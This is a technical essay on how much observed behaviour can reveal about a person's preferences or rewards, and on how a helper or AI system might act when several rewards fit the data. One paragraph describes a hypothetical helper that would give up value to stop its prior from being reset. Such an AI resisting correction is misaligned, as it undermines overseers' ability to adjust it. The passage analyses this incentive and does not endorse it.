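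In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis gave the interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl, which is the fullest kind of white-box access. Lewis still needed principles to get from those facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does. Another, Lewis's version of the principle of charity, is roughly that Karl should believe and desire what we would in his place.

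Charity rules out the perverse account of Nadia, because hardly anyone in her place would want one dessert and always take the other. It helps less with the harder question of whether the cake is a treat or a lapse, because an interpreter's answer would depend on whether they would want to eat less sugar in her place.

W. V. Quine doubted that such questions always have an answer. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word could mean a rabbit or an attached part of a rabbit. Either meaning fits everything the speakers are disposed to say, as long as the linguist adjusts the rest of the translation to match. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Lewis was more hopeful, and wrote that finding two perfect but different interpretations of Karl would only prove that we had not yet found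 all the constraints.

If Quine's doubt applies to wants, there may be no fact about whether Tomas likes being at the clinic or only likes getting there. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* shows why this is a bigger problem for wants than for physics. Its example is a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist would get the same predictions from either theory, but a helper who believes that Tomas likes getting to the clinic will act differently from one who believes he likes being there. If there is no fact about which he likes, neither helper is mistaken, but each still has to decide what to do for him.

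### When the ranking has gaps

Economists usually assume that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent. Suppose Ana has two job offers at the same salary, one in a town and one in a village, and can't say that either is better. If she were indifferent, an extra €100 for the village job would make her prefer it. If she still can't say that either is better, she seems to have no ranking of the two jobs. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

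An observer may be unable to tell whether someone lacks a preference or has a hidden one. Suppose Ana faces the choice on many days with different salaries. She picks each job half the time when the salaries are within €10,000 of each other, and otherwise always takes the better-paid job. She may be unable to rank the jobs when the gap is that small, and so pick at random. Or she may always have a definite preference, which changes from day to day for reasons she keeps to herself. On half the days she values the town at €10,000 more than the village, and on the other half she values the village at €10,000 more. Both explanations give the same choice probabilities at every pair of salaries, so they are observationally equivalent.

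Whether her preference is hidden or missing matters to someone choosing on her behalf. If it is hidden, picking the wrong job on a given day can cost her the equivalent of €10,000, so the helper should find out what kind of day it is. Finding out would not help if the preference is missing.

Response times would help only if we knew how fast people choose when they can't compare the options. If Ana has a hidden preference, she should choose quickly when the salaries are equal, because the difference in value between the jobs is large. But someone who can't compare two jobs might also choose quickly, by mentally tossing a coin. We could ask Ana, and she might sincerely answer that she can't compare them, but people don't always notice their own leanings.

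Other people have a preference within every pair but no overall ranking. Take three lottery tickets: A pays €100 with a 30% chance, B pays €90 with a 35% chance, and C pays €80 with a 40% chance. Someone might prefer B to A and C to B, accepting a little less money each time for a slightly better chance, but prefer A to C because A's prize is much larger. Critics have long argued that such cycles might just be noise in the choices of people who do have an overall ranking.

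Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to look for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in two sets of choices between gambles. Among the cycles of options for which their method revealed every preference, the preferences were circular in 19% of cases in one set and 14% in the other. A fixed ranking combined with random noise can't explain these cases, whatever the shape of the noise. The method assumes that people have a preference within every pair, so it can't detect missing preferences. A reward function can't exactly represent people with circular or missing preferences, because it always puts the options in a single order.

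### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Some critics think that preferences are the wrong thing to look for. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. Most didn't define values and used preferences instead. Smart and colleagues call this approach "preferentist", a term from a 2024 paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who identified three assumptions behind it: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that training AI systems on preference data is a sound way to make them safe.

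The sample probably overstates how much the field relies on preferences, because Smart and colleagues collected papers that cited four influential ones, at least three of which were about training systems on human feedback. The first assumption is still worth questioning, because if it is false, an observer could identify someone's preferences exactly and still not know their values. For example, a man who skips a friend's funeral because he is tired may prefer to stay home and also believe he should have gone.

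Smart and colleagues also contrast the view that all value comes down to one quantity, such as pleasure, with the view that love, knowledge and justice are each good in their own right. On the second view, we should expect gaps like Ana's, because there may be no common unit for comparing the goods the two jobs offer. Smart and colleagues also warn that developers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters. Labels from these models can't add evidence about people beyond what went into building the models.

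The critics want researchers to study values in their social setting, as anthropologists do, attending to what people mean by their actions. This would give an interpreter much more evidence than a list of choices, and it might well reveal that the man regrets missing the funeral. Interpreters would still need something like the principle of charity, because two of them who know all the same facts about him can still disagree about whether the regret or the tiredness better reflects what he values.

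## What happens to beliefs about the part that data cannot reach?

Bayes' rule leaves these beliefs unchanged. If two explanations of a person's behaviour give the same probability to everything an observer could see, the observer's odds between them will be the same after a million observations as before the first. An observer who started with a single probability keeps it, although no evidence supports it, and one who started with a range of probabilities keeps the whole range.

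### Odds that never move

While the clinic door is open, Tomas's behaviour fits both the place reward, under which he likes being at the clinic, and the trip reward, under which he likes getting there. Call them A and B. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after any data:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Both rewards predict that Tomas sets out from home on 71% of mornings, and they make the same predictions about everything else he does. The fraction in the first square brackets is therefore always 1. An observer who considers only these two rewards and starts with a probability of 0.4 on A will still have 0.4 after watching him for fifty years.

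The probability of A can change if the observer also considers an explanation that the data can rule out. Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for a third explanation, that Tomas hates the clinic. His regular visits soon rule out that explanation, and the probabilities of A and B rise to 0.4 and 0.6. The odds of A to B stay at 2 to 3.

An observer who is unwilling to name one probability may instead hold a set of priors, in which the probability of A runs from 0.2 to 0.6. The usual way to update such a set is to apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately. The data leave the probability of A unchanged under every prior, so the range is still 0.2 to 0.6. Two observers who start at opposite ends of this range will never agree, even if they share all their records.

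### The price of a single prior

San Martín and González (2010) quote the statistician Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". This is true in the sense that the calculation always gives an answer. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, accepted the point, provided that the prior probabilities sum to 1, but added that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the data leave the probabilities unchanged.

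The calculation can fail if the prior probabilities don't have a finite total. Researchers sometimes use such a prior when they want to avoid favouring any value, by spreading their belief evenly over all numbers. With enough data this often does no harm, because the data concentrate the belief somewhere. But Poirier warns that in a non-identified model the result may still not be a probability distribution. Tomas's rewards are an example, because the potential that turns one reward into another can be any number, and the open-door data give no reason to favour some values over others.

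Spreading belief evenly over a limited range isn't neutral either, because the result depends on which quantity the belief is spread over. Ines puts up with a nuisance of up to 2 to carry her umbrella, which fits any probability of rain p if getting wet is a harm of 2/p. Suppose two observers know that p is between 10% and 100%, so the harm is between 2 and 20. On the morning with the heavy bags, when carrying the umbrella is a nuisance of 5, it matters whether the harm is above 5. An observer who treats all values of p as equally likely puts the chance of this at 33%, while one who treats all values of the harm as equally likely puts it at 83%. Both are trying to assume nothing, but watching Ines's usual habits will never bring their estimates closer together.

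Data change beliefs about an unidentified quantity when the prior links it to an identified one. Suppose a pollster thinks that support for a tram among people who answer her survey is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. She also thinks the probability that most non-respondents favour the tram is 30% in the first case and 80% in the second. Before the survey, her probability that most of them favour it is 55%, the average of the two. If the survey shows 60% support, this probability rises to 80%. The 80% figure was already in her prior, so the rise does not show that the survey measured non-respondents' views, and further interviews with people who answer will not change that figure.

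A reasoner with a single prior also has a reason to protect it. Suppose a helper can give Tomas either a room at the clinic, worth 10 to him under A and nothing under B, or a season ticket for the bus, worth nothing under A and 10 under B. With a probability of 0.4 on A, the helper expects the room to be worth 4 and the ticket 6, so it chooses the ticket. If someone reset the 0.4 to 0.6, it would choose the room, which it now expects to be worth 2 less than the ticket. It would therefore give up as much as 2 to prevent the change, even though the change would not affect its predictions about what Tomas does. The discussion under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same point about someone who cares whether the invisible angels exist.

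### Intervals that leave out possible answers

Bayesians often summarise their conclusions with a *credible set*, a range that contains the true value with, for example, 95% probability. The usual choice is the highest-posterior-density set, which is the smallest such range. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, showed that in large samples these sets exclude parts of the estimated identified set. Frequentist confidence sets, designed to cover the true value in a given share of repeated samples, extend beyond the ends of the estimated identified set.

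In the tram survey, the identified set runs from 0.48 to 0.68. Suppose a Bayesian's belief about support among the silent people peaks at 50% and falls off evenly to zero at 0% and 100%. With unlimited data, the 95% credible set for support in the whole city then runs from about 0.502 to 0.658. It leaves out every value in the identified set at which the tram lacks a majority, and this Bayesian is 98% sure that the tram has a majority. A colleague who treats every level of silent support as equally likely is 90% sure. A frequentist with 800 answers, who adds the conventional margin to each end of the identified set, reports a range from about 0.45 to 0.71.

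If the true share were 0.49, almost every large survey would give the first Bayesian a credible set that excludes it. The calculation is correct, and the set excludes 0.49 because the prior made such a low share unlikely. But a reader who sees only the interval would probably assume that the survey had ruled out 0.49.

### Allowing every prior

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, proposed a way to keep Bayes' rule without hiding how much depends on the prior. They split the prior into a *revisable* part, which covers what the data can measure, such as support among people who answer, and an *unrevisable* part, which covers how belief is spread within the identified set. They ask the researcher for a single prior on the revisable part and allow every possible prior on the unrevisable part.

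The method gives a lowest and a highest probability for a claim instead of a single one. The lowest is the probability that the claim holds throughout the identified set, and the highest is the probability that it holds somewhere in the set. With 800 answers and no strong prior views about the people who answer, the probability that a majority of the city favours the tram is at least about 10% and at most nearly 100%. With 80,000 answers, the lowest probability falls to almost zero.

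So collecting more data widened the range. With 800 answers, there was still some chance that the lower end of the identified set was above one half, which would have settled the question whatever the people who did not answer thought. With the larger survey, it is almost certain that the answer depends on them. For the claim that at least 45% favour the tram, more data narrow the range, raising the lowest probability from about 97% to nearly 100%.

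Giacomini and Kitagawa also collect the average value that each prior implies after the data. As the sample grows, these averages fill exactly the identified set if it has no holes. If it has holes, the averages fill those too. Suppose that Nadia either prefers cake to fruit by 1 or prefers fruit to cake by 1. The averages then run from one value to the other and include 0, which would mean that she is indifferent, although she has a preference under both explanations.

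The method can also measure how much a particular prior narrows the range. With unlimited data, the 95% range for the tram that holds under every prior is the identified set, which is 0.20 wide. The first Bayesian's credible set is about 0.155 wide, so that prior narrows the range by about 22%.

Priors can matter a great deal in real research. Giacomini and Kitagawa re-examined a standard model of how monetary policy changes affect the economy. Economists often assume only the direction of some of the effects, which leaves the rest partially identified, and then choose a supposedly neutral prior. Giacomini and Kitagawa found that the assumptions about direction narrowed the answer very little, so the choice of prior largely drove the usual Bayesian results. When they allowed for all priors, every 90% range they reported included zero.

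They claim only that researchers should be able to see what the choice of one prior does, not that researchers ought to use many. Allowing every prior can also discard real knowledge. In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) say that a single prior and the set of all priors are both often poor descriptions of what a researcher knows, and they propose sets in between. The set from 0.2 to 0.6 for Tomas is of this kind. An observer could get it by giving 60% weight to a best guess of one third for A and leaving the other 40% open. The lowest probability of A is then 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, and the highest is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

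### An interval that moves but does not shrink

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives an example of how very informative data can leave the ambiguity as large as before. An official is deciding whether to adopt a policy in her region after a study elsewhere. The policy's effect in the study population is either −2 or 2, and she thinks these equally likely. The effect in her region may differ by up to 1 in either direction, so it is between −3 and −1 in the first case and between 1 and 3 in the second. She has no view about where in those ranges it lies.

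The study returns a good or a bad result, and the result is correct with probability p. After a bad result, the effect in the study population is −2 with probability p. If m is the average effect she would expect in her region in that case, and n is the average she would expect in the other, her overall expectation is

p × m + (1 − p) × n

Putting in the lowest values, m = −3 and n = 1, gives 1 − 4p. The highest values, m = −1 and n = 3, give 3 − 4p. The difference is 2 whatever p is.

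In the last column of the table, the official also believes that the local effect is zero on average. Then n must equal −m, so her expectation before the study is 0 under every prior she still allows.

| Accuracy of the study (p) | Expected local effect after a bad result | The same, if she believes the average effect is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no better than a coin) | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −2 to 0 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
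| 1 | −3 to −1 | −3 to −1 |

In the middle column, an accurate study moves the interval down without narrowing it. That can still be enough for a decision. If p is above 0.75, a bad result puts the whole interval below zero, so the official knows she should reject the policy, even though she is no more certain how harmful it would be. Lim proves that for prior sets like this one, updating changes the odds between identified sets but not the beliefs within each one.

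In the last column, better data create ambiguity where there was none. The extra belief linked the two cases so that any error in one offset an error in the other. Once the study shows which case is true, the errors no longer offset each other.

This conflicts with a basic property of Bayesian belief. A reasoner with one prior can't expect evidence to push their belief in a particular direction, because the average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, equals the present one. Similarly, for a set of priors, the average of the possible later sets should equal the present set. The official in the middle column meets this requirement. If p is 0.75, her expectation will run from −2 to 0 after a bad result and from 0 to 2 after a good one. These ranges average to −1 to 1, where she started. The last column fails the requirement, because the ranges are −1.5 to −0.5 and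 0.5 to 1.5, which average to −0.5 to 0.5, although she started at exactly 0.

Lim's main theorem covers prior sets whose members all predict the data equally well. Such a set meets the requirement exactly when it has one fixed division of probability between the identified sets, combined freely with some collection of beliefs inside each. The 0.2–0.6 set for Tomas passes, as do the sets that allow every prior. Any set that ties beliefs inside one identified set to beliefs inside another fails. Lim concludes that people should guard against the worst case after seeing the data only if their prior set passes.

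Lim acknowledges that the theorem is demanding. It excludes the natural belief that a study's errors cancel out on average. An official who holds that belief may prefer to keep it and stop judging each result separately. Lim's benchmark allows this, since the official chooses a complete plan before seeing the study's results.

Averaging over the priors removes the ambiguity only by using weights that evidence cannot support. An observer of Tomas could put a 50% probability on each end of the 0.2–0.6 range, which gives 0.4 for A and turns the set back into a single prior. Lim points out that the data would never change these weights, because the data are equally probable under every prior in the set.

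### Evidence of unknown reliability

Other kinds of ambiguity can disappear with experience. Suppose the official in Lim's example doesn't know how accurate the study is, only that p is between 0.5 and 1. After one bad result, her expectation could be anywhere from −3 to 1, an interval twice as wide as before. If she can repeat the study many times, and each result has the same accuracy, above 0.5, the more frequent result will be the correct one. Her interval then shrinks to −3 to −1 or to 1 to 3. The ambiguity about the study's accuracy is gone, and only the ambiguity from partial identification remains.

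She would learn less if the accuracy could change from one study to the next, and her conclusions would depend on how she updated her beliefs. *Improving Robust Decisions with Data* (Cheng, 2026) illustrates this with a film service that wants to know how many future users will like a film. The service knows that either every user likes it with probability 1/3, or each user likes it with probability 3/5 or 1, in a pattern that nobody can predict. The true probability is 1/3.

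If the service applies Bayes' rule to each possible explanation separately, it learns nothing about future users, because every explanation treats users as independent of each other. It can instead use maximum likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), and keep only the explanations that make the data most probable. Suppose one user in three likes the film. For each group of three, the true explanation gives the data a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.148. An explanation in which the user who liked the film had a probability of 1 of liking it, and the other two had a probability of 3/5, gives 1 × 2/5 × 2/5 = 0.16. The service therefore discards the true explanation, and more data makes it more confident in its mistaken conclusion.

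Cheng instead keeps every possibility whose average probability is close to the share of users who liked the film. An average of 1/3 is impossible if everyone's probability is at least 3/5, so only the true possibility remains. Cheng also describes a 2025 model of learning by Reshidi and colleagues. In that model, updating each possibility separately leaves permanent ambiguity, which Cheng's method removes.

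None of these methods would narrow the 0.2–0.6 range for Tomas. Maximum likelihood updating discards none of the priors, since they all make the data equally probable, and comparing averages with observed frequencies doesn't help when A and B predict the same frequencies.

### Two kinds of gap in a ranking

A helper with a set of priors may be unable to rank two options under a cautious rule that ranks one higher only if every prior in the set agrees. With the probability of A between 0.2 and 0.6, the room at the clinic is worth between 6 less and 2 more to Tomas than the season ticket, so the helper ranks neither above the other. Raising the room's value by 1 doesn't change this. As in the small-improvement argument about Ana's job offers, this indicates a gap in the ranking, not indifference.

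Ana's gap may have come from having no common measure for the two jobs rather than from her beliefs. Similarly, suppose a second helper knows all about Tomas but has to weigh his comfort against his independence. The room gives him 10 units of comfort, the ticket gives him 10 units of independence, and the helper accepts any weight on comfort from 20% to 60%, with the rest on independence. The arithmetic and the gap are the same as before.

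We can normally use evidence to tell the two kinds of gap apart. Suppose somebody blocks the clinic door. Tomas tries to go to the clinic on half of all mornings under the place reward, and on more than 99.9% under the trip reward. If he doesn't try one morning, every probability of the place reward in the first helper's set rises above 99%, and the helper chooses the room. If he tries ten mornings in a row, they all fall below 0.2%, and it chooses the ticket. The second helper could watch the same mornings without getting any closer to a choice, because its difficulty does not concern what Tomas does.

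If the door always stays open, the first helper's gap lasts as long as the second's, and somebody who saw only their choices could not tell them apart. A helper with a single prior of 0.4 has no gap and gives Tomas the ticket every time.

The permanence depends on the two rewards being exactly equivalent. If the door jammed even occasionally, the first helper's gap would eventually close. Either helper can also close its gap without evidence. The first might adopt a normative assumption, such as a version of the principle of charity, and the second might settle on a weight after thinking about it.

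An observer who assumes nothing about Nadia's mistakes has no equivalent of the blocked door. A helper that is unsure whether she prefers cake or fruit still differs from one that can't decide how to weigh pleasure against health, because the first thinks there is a right answer it doesn't know. If Quine's doubt extends to wants and there is no right answer, that difference disappears.

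## Which decisions does the remaining ambiguity affect, and how can they be made?

Ambiguity about a person's rewards affects a decision only if the best action differs between rewards that fit the data equally well. This is rare when a helper plans for the environment where the data was collected, but common when the plan involves new options or a changed world. Several rules can still pick an option in those cases, but they give different answers, and most of them compare the sizes of different rewards, which behaviour may not reveal.

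### When every reward gives the same answer

While the clinic door is open, Tomas's best plan under either the place reward or the trip reward is to go to the clinic and stay there. A helper who only has to plan for him in that environment can use either reward, or any other shaped version, without knowing which is true.

Skalse and colleagues turned this observation into a general test. Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward R would produce, and let g(R) be the answer needed for the intended use, such as the best plan. The data are good enough for the use if, for every pair of rewards R₁ and R₂,

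f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Rewards that can't be distinguished using the data must therefore give the same answer, which is Dufour and Hsiao's definition of an identifiable function applied to rewards. The decision to build the tram at 45% support also meets this definition.

Most of the common data sources are enough to find the best plan in an unchanged environment, but error-free comparisons are not. Suppose Tomas's comparisons show that he ranks a day at the clinic above a day at home, and a day at home above a day stranded on a broken-down bus. The bus breaks down one day in five. If the three days are worth 1, 0 and −1 to him, setting out for the clinic is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so he should go. If they are worth 1, 0 and −10, setting out is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so he should stay at home. Both sets of values put the days in the same order, so the order alone isn't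 enough to settle a choice that involves chance.

Skalse and colleagues add that it is safer if a learned reward ranks all plans correctly, not just the best one, because programs trained on it often fall short of the best plan. Potential shaping also preserves this full ranking, as long as the environment stays the same.

### Predicting what people will do after a change

Economists usually infer rewards to predict how people will behave under a new policy. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, call such a prediction identified if every reward that fits the data leads to the same new behaviour. They assume that the researcher knows the discount factor and the kind of noise in people's choices, and that rewards depend only on the state and the action. Under those assumptions, past behaviour determines the rewards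 except for potential shaping. The predictions therefore agree if and only if the candidate rewards still differ only by potential shaping under the new policy.

| Change | Do past choices settle the new behaviour? |
|---|---|
| A bonus or charge of a known amount | Yes |
| One option disappears and nothing else changes | Yes |
| Every reward grows by the same factor | Yes |
| One reward grows by a percentage | Only in special cases |
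| A new option appears | Only if it is a suitable combination of existing options |
| Actions lead to different places than before | Only in special cases |

Suppose somebody gives Tomas a bonus worth 1 for every day he stays at home. Adding this bonus to both the place reward and the trip reward leaves the difference between them unchanged, so both predict that he will set out on only 27% of mornings, down from 71%.

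Removing an option works for the same reason. If Leo can have tea, coffee or water, and picks them on 60%, 30% and 10% of afternoons, the exponential formula predicts that he will pick coffee 75% of the time when the tea runs out. The prediction relies on his choices being noisy, because if he had picked tea every time, his record wouldn't show what he would drink without it.

Percentage changes are riskier because they act on a reward whose size the data don't determine. For example, a scheme might double whatever reward Tomas gets for setting out for the clinic. Under the place reward he gets 0 for setting out, so nothing changes. Under the trip reward he gets 18 instead of 9, and his best plan becomes shuttling back and forth. He would leave the clinic on about 98% of days to make the trip again, compared with 29% under the place reward.

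Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated market. A researcher who can't see firms' fixed costs may set them to zero, which makes staying in business look very profitable. To match the observed choices, the model must then have high entry costs and high scrap values (what a firm gets when it closes). This model fits the data perfectly, but if the government pays a percentage of entry costs, the inflated costs make the subsidy so large that firms in the model profit from entering and leaving repeatedly.

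Their second application uses real data on American farmland. Owners decide each year whether to plant crops, and switching between uses costs money. An earlier study by Paul Scott had identified the model by setting some of the switching costs to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used data on land resale prices to test those zeros, and rejected them. Scott's version of the model and theirs predicted the same long-run response of planting to a lasting change in crop returns. But for an increase in the cost of replanting, which a fertiliser tax might cause, the two versions predicted responses in opposite directions. The model's assumptions determine how returns affect owners, but not the switching costs. In many cases a researcher can tell from the transition probabilities alone, before estimating any rewards, whether a prediction depends on assumptions like Scott's.

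Predicting how people will behave is not enough to determine how much better or worse off they will be. Suppose everything came to matter twice as much to Tomas. Under both rewards, he would then set out on 86% of mornings. If he is at the clinic when the change happens, he becomes better off by 10 under the place reward, because a lifetime there is now worth 20 instead of 10. Under the trip reward he is no better off, because a lifetime of staying there was worth 0 and still is. For a bonus of a known amount, however, the data determine both the gain and the behaviour.

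When a prediction isn't identified, a researcher can still report a range. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues give methods for calculating bounds on behaviour and on average welfare gains. Sometimes the bounds are too wide to be useful. For example, the rewards that fit Tomas's earlier behaviour are consistent with him trying the clinic door on any share of mornings, from 0 to 100%, when somebody is blocking it.

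### A machine that can do more than its teacher

People usually learn a reward, instead of copying behaviour, because they want a machine to improve on what people do. Rawat and Rust describe a project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. They believe it is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning. The project is also close to the safe case, because travellers could already take the recommended routes and the roads work the same way whoever does the planning.

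A machine with abilities that its teacher lacks is often in the unsafe case. Suppose a helper has a fast car and can take Tomas to the clinic and home again on the same day, which he could not do alone. It seems natural to value the round trip as the reward for going plus the reward for leaving. The place reward and the trip reward, which were interchangeable while Tomas travelled alone, then lead to different plans. Under the place reward, the round trip is worth 0 + 1 = 1. Making it every day is worth 10 and moving to the clinic for good is worth 9, so the helper should drive him there and back every day. Under the trip reward, the round trip is worth 9 − 9 = 0. If the helper makes a round trip today, the best it can do next is take him to the clinic tomorrow, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 now. Taking him today and letting him stay is worth 9, so the helper should do that instead.

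A new option is harmless if it only mixes old ones. If the helper tossed a coin each morning to decide whether Tomas goes or stays, the reward and the chance of ending up at the clinic would both be averages of the existing ones, and all the shaped rewards would agree about the new option's value relative to the others. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that a new option must be a combination of this kind to be harmless. The weights on the existing rewards must add up to one, and the transition probabilities must combine to match. The car doesn't meet this condition because its weights add up to two.

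A machine can also leave the safe case without gaining new options, for example by succeeding more often than its teacher at the same actions. That changes the transition probabilities, and therefore the behaviour that shaped rewards predict. Assuming that Tomas's reward depends only on where he is would resolve the question about the car, but his behaviour could not confirm that assumption.

### Choosing when the rewards disagree

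Suppose a helper can move Tomas into a flat above the clinic (option x), buy him a warm coat for the journey (option y), or do nothing. Under reward A he likes being at the clinic, and under reward B he likes the journey there. Regret is again the shortfall from the best option.

| Option | Worth under A | Worth under B | Regret under A | Regret under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (flat) | 10 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
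| y (coat) | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The most demanding rule ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good under every reward and better under some. Decision theorists call this *dominance*, and Manski reports a consensus that choices should respect it. Here y is better than doing nothing under both rewards, but neither x nor y dominates the other.

The result is a partial ranking, like the one that Bernheim and Rangel get from inconsistent choices. Kasy (2016), in *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies*, showed that how completely government policies can be ranked depends on the assumptions, on which policies are possible, and on how much the planner cares about different people. Suppose a school programme changes poor pupils' test scores by between +1 and +5 points and those of an equal number of richer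 pupils by between −3 and +1. If all pupils count equally, the average change lies between −1 and +3, so the programme can't be ranked against having no programme. If the planner makes the value judgement that poor pupils count four times as much, the range is 0.2 to 4.2 and the programme ranks higher.

A partial ranking doesn't always determine a choice. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed adding a default, which a person leaves only for an option that is better under every probability distribution they consider. If the helper's default is to do nothing and it allows any probabilities for A and B, it buys the coat and rejects the flat, which might be worth −1.

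The default also prevents a series of trades from leading to a worse outcome. For example, a slightly better flat might be worth 11 under A and 0 under B. A helper that swapped freely between options it couldn't rank might trade this flat for the coat, and then the coat for the original flat, which is worse under both rewards. The default rules out both trades because neither is a certain improvement.

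*Maximin* picks the option whose worst result is best. The worst results are −1 for x, 1 for y and 0 for doing nothing, so it picks y. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 3 for x, 9 for y and 10 for doing nothing, so it picks x. *Expected utility* needs a probability p for reward A. Then x is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and y is worth p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p, so x is better when p is above 0.25.

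The helper's prior set for A runs from 0.2 to 0.6, and watching Tomas use the open door will never narrow it. The threshold of 0.25 lies inside the set, so the flat is better under some of these priors and the coat under others. If the helper guards against the worst prior in the set instead of the worst reward, x has a value of 1.2 and y has a value of 1.4, so the coat is still better, but by much less than before.

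### If one reward counts ten times as much

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that a point under A and a point under B are equally important. Tomas's behaviour may not show whether that is true, because an observer who doesn't know how noisy his choices are can't tell B from ten times B.

If we multiply all the utilities under B by 10, x (the flat) is worth −10 there and y (the coat) is worth 20. The largest regret of x rises to 30 while that of y stays at 9, so minimax regret now selects the coat. The flat has higher expected utility only if the probability of A is above 30/39, or about 0.77, which is outside the prior set. The coat therefore has higher expected utility under every prior in the set, although nothing the helper could observe has changed.

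Maximin happens to pick the same option after the multiplication, but not after a change in the zero point. Adding 5 to everything under B changes none of Tomas's choices, but it raises the worst result for x to 4 while the worst for y stays at 1, so maximin switches to the flat. The next table compares the rules in all three cases.

| Rule | Original numbers | B multiplied by 10 | 5 added to everything under B |
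|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the default only if every reward agrees | y | y | y |
| Maximin | y | y | x |
| Minimax regret | x | y | x |
| Expected utility with probability 0.4 for A | x | y | x |

Only the first rule gives the same answer whatever the scale and zero point, because it compares options within one reward at a time. If it is applied to a limited set of priors instead of every reward, its answer can change with the scale. With the original numbers, the flat beats doing nothing for every probability of A from 0.2 to 0.6. With B multiplied by 10, the flat is worth −6 when the probability of A is 0.2, so it no longer beats doing nothing under every prior.

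Expected utility depends on a reward's probability and scale only through their product. A helper that multiplies the scale of reward B by ten would make the same choices if it instead kept the original scale and multiplied B's odds by ten. Ines's beliefs and the harm of getting wet could not be separated for the same reason. A prior over rewards therefore has no meaning for decisions until the helper also fixes a common unit.

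One common repair is to rescale each reward so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. Under A, the flat then scores 1, the coat 0.1 and doing nothing 0. Under B, they score 0, 1 and 0.33. Minimax regret narrowly picks the coat, whose largest regret is 0.9, against 1 for the flat. But adding an option that nobody would choose can reverse this result. If we add one worth 0 under A and −10 under B, the flat's score under B rises from 0 to 0.75. Its largest regret falls to 0.25, so minimax regret picks the flat.

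The repair is a normative assumption about how strongly a person with one set of wants feels compared with a person with another. The assumption may be reasonable, but a helper that uses it should treat its choice between the flat and the coat as based on that assumption, not on what Tomas did.

### Robust reward learning

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) apply worst-case reasoning to the feasible set. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set and act as if it were the true one, without estimating how bad the outcome could be. They also object that Skalse and colleagues' test is only pass or fail. A data source fails if a single pair of rewards gives different answers, even if the difference hardly matters.

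Their alternative starts with a loss for each use, which measures how bad an output would be if a given reward were true. For planning, the loss is the plan's regret. The method chooses the output whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli call this output's largest loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for that use. In the original example with x and y, the uninformativeness is 3, the flat's largest regret. It is 0 for a decision on which every reward agrees.

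The Rob-ReL algorithm handles one use, estimating how much a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the lowest and highest values this preference could take across all the rewards that fit the data, then reports the midpoint, with half the width of the range as the largest possible error. Dominitz and Manski recommend the same procedure for polls.

They illustrated it with a simulated person called Alice, who travels for five steps along a three-lane road dotted with balls, squares and triangles. Passing a ball is worth 0.7 to her, a square 0.1 and a triangle 0.2. The algorithm received only six pieces of feedback, all demonstrations or comparisons that fitted these values, and had to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. The rewards that fitted the feedback allowed anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reported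 the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

This is only a limited improvement. For a single number, choosing the midpoint can at best halve the largest possible error, because no value in a range is further from the truth than the range's full width. The range for Alice also includes zero, so the feedback didn't show which policy she preferred. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that some problems have no robust solution and that the user must then collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. Their method also assumes that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The error of 0.82 is measured on that scale, and allowing larger rewards would generally widen the range.

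If the task is to report a reward, the one with the smallest worst-case error may lie outside the feasible set. For example, Nadia prefers either cake or fruit by 1, and this reward treats her as indifferent, which fits neither explanation. The compromise makes sense only if the goal is to limit the largest possible error.

### Acting without adopting a theory

The usual way to act on a learned reward is to choose the most plausible reward, then find the best plan for it. Suppose the helper gives A a probability of 0.4. B is more likely, so the helper buys the coat, which is worth 1.6 on average under its own beliefs, even though the flat is worth 3.4. This method ignores what the helper knew about A, including how much was at stake.

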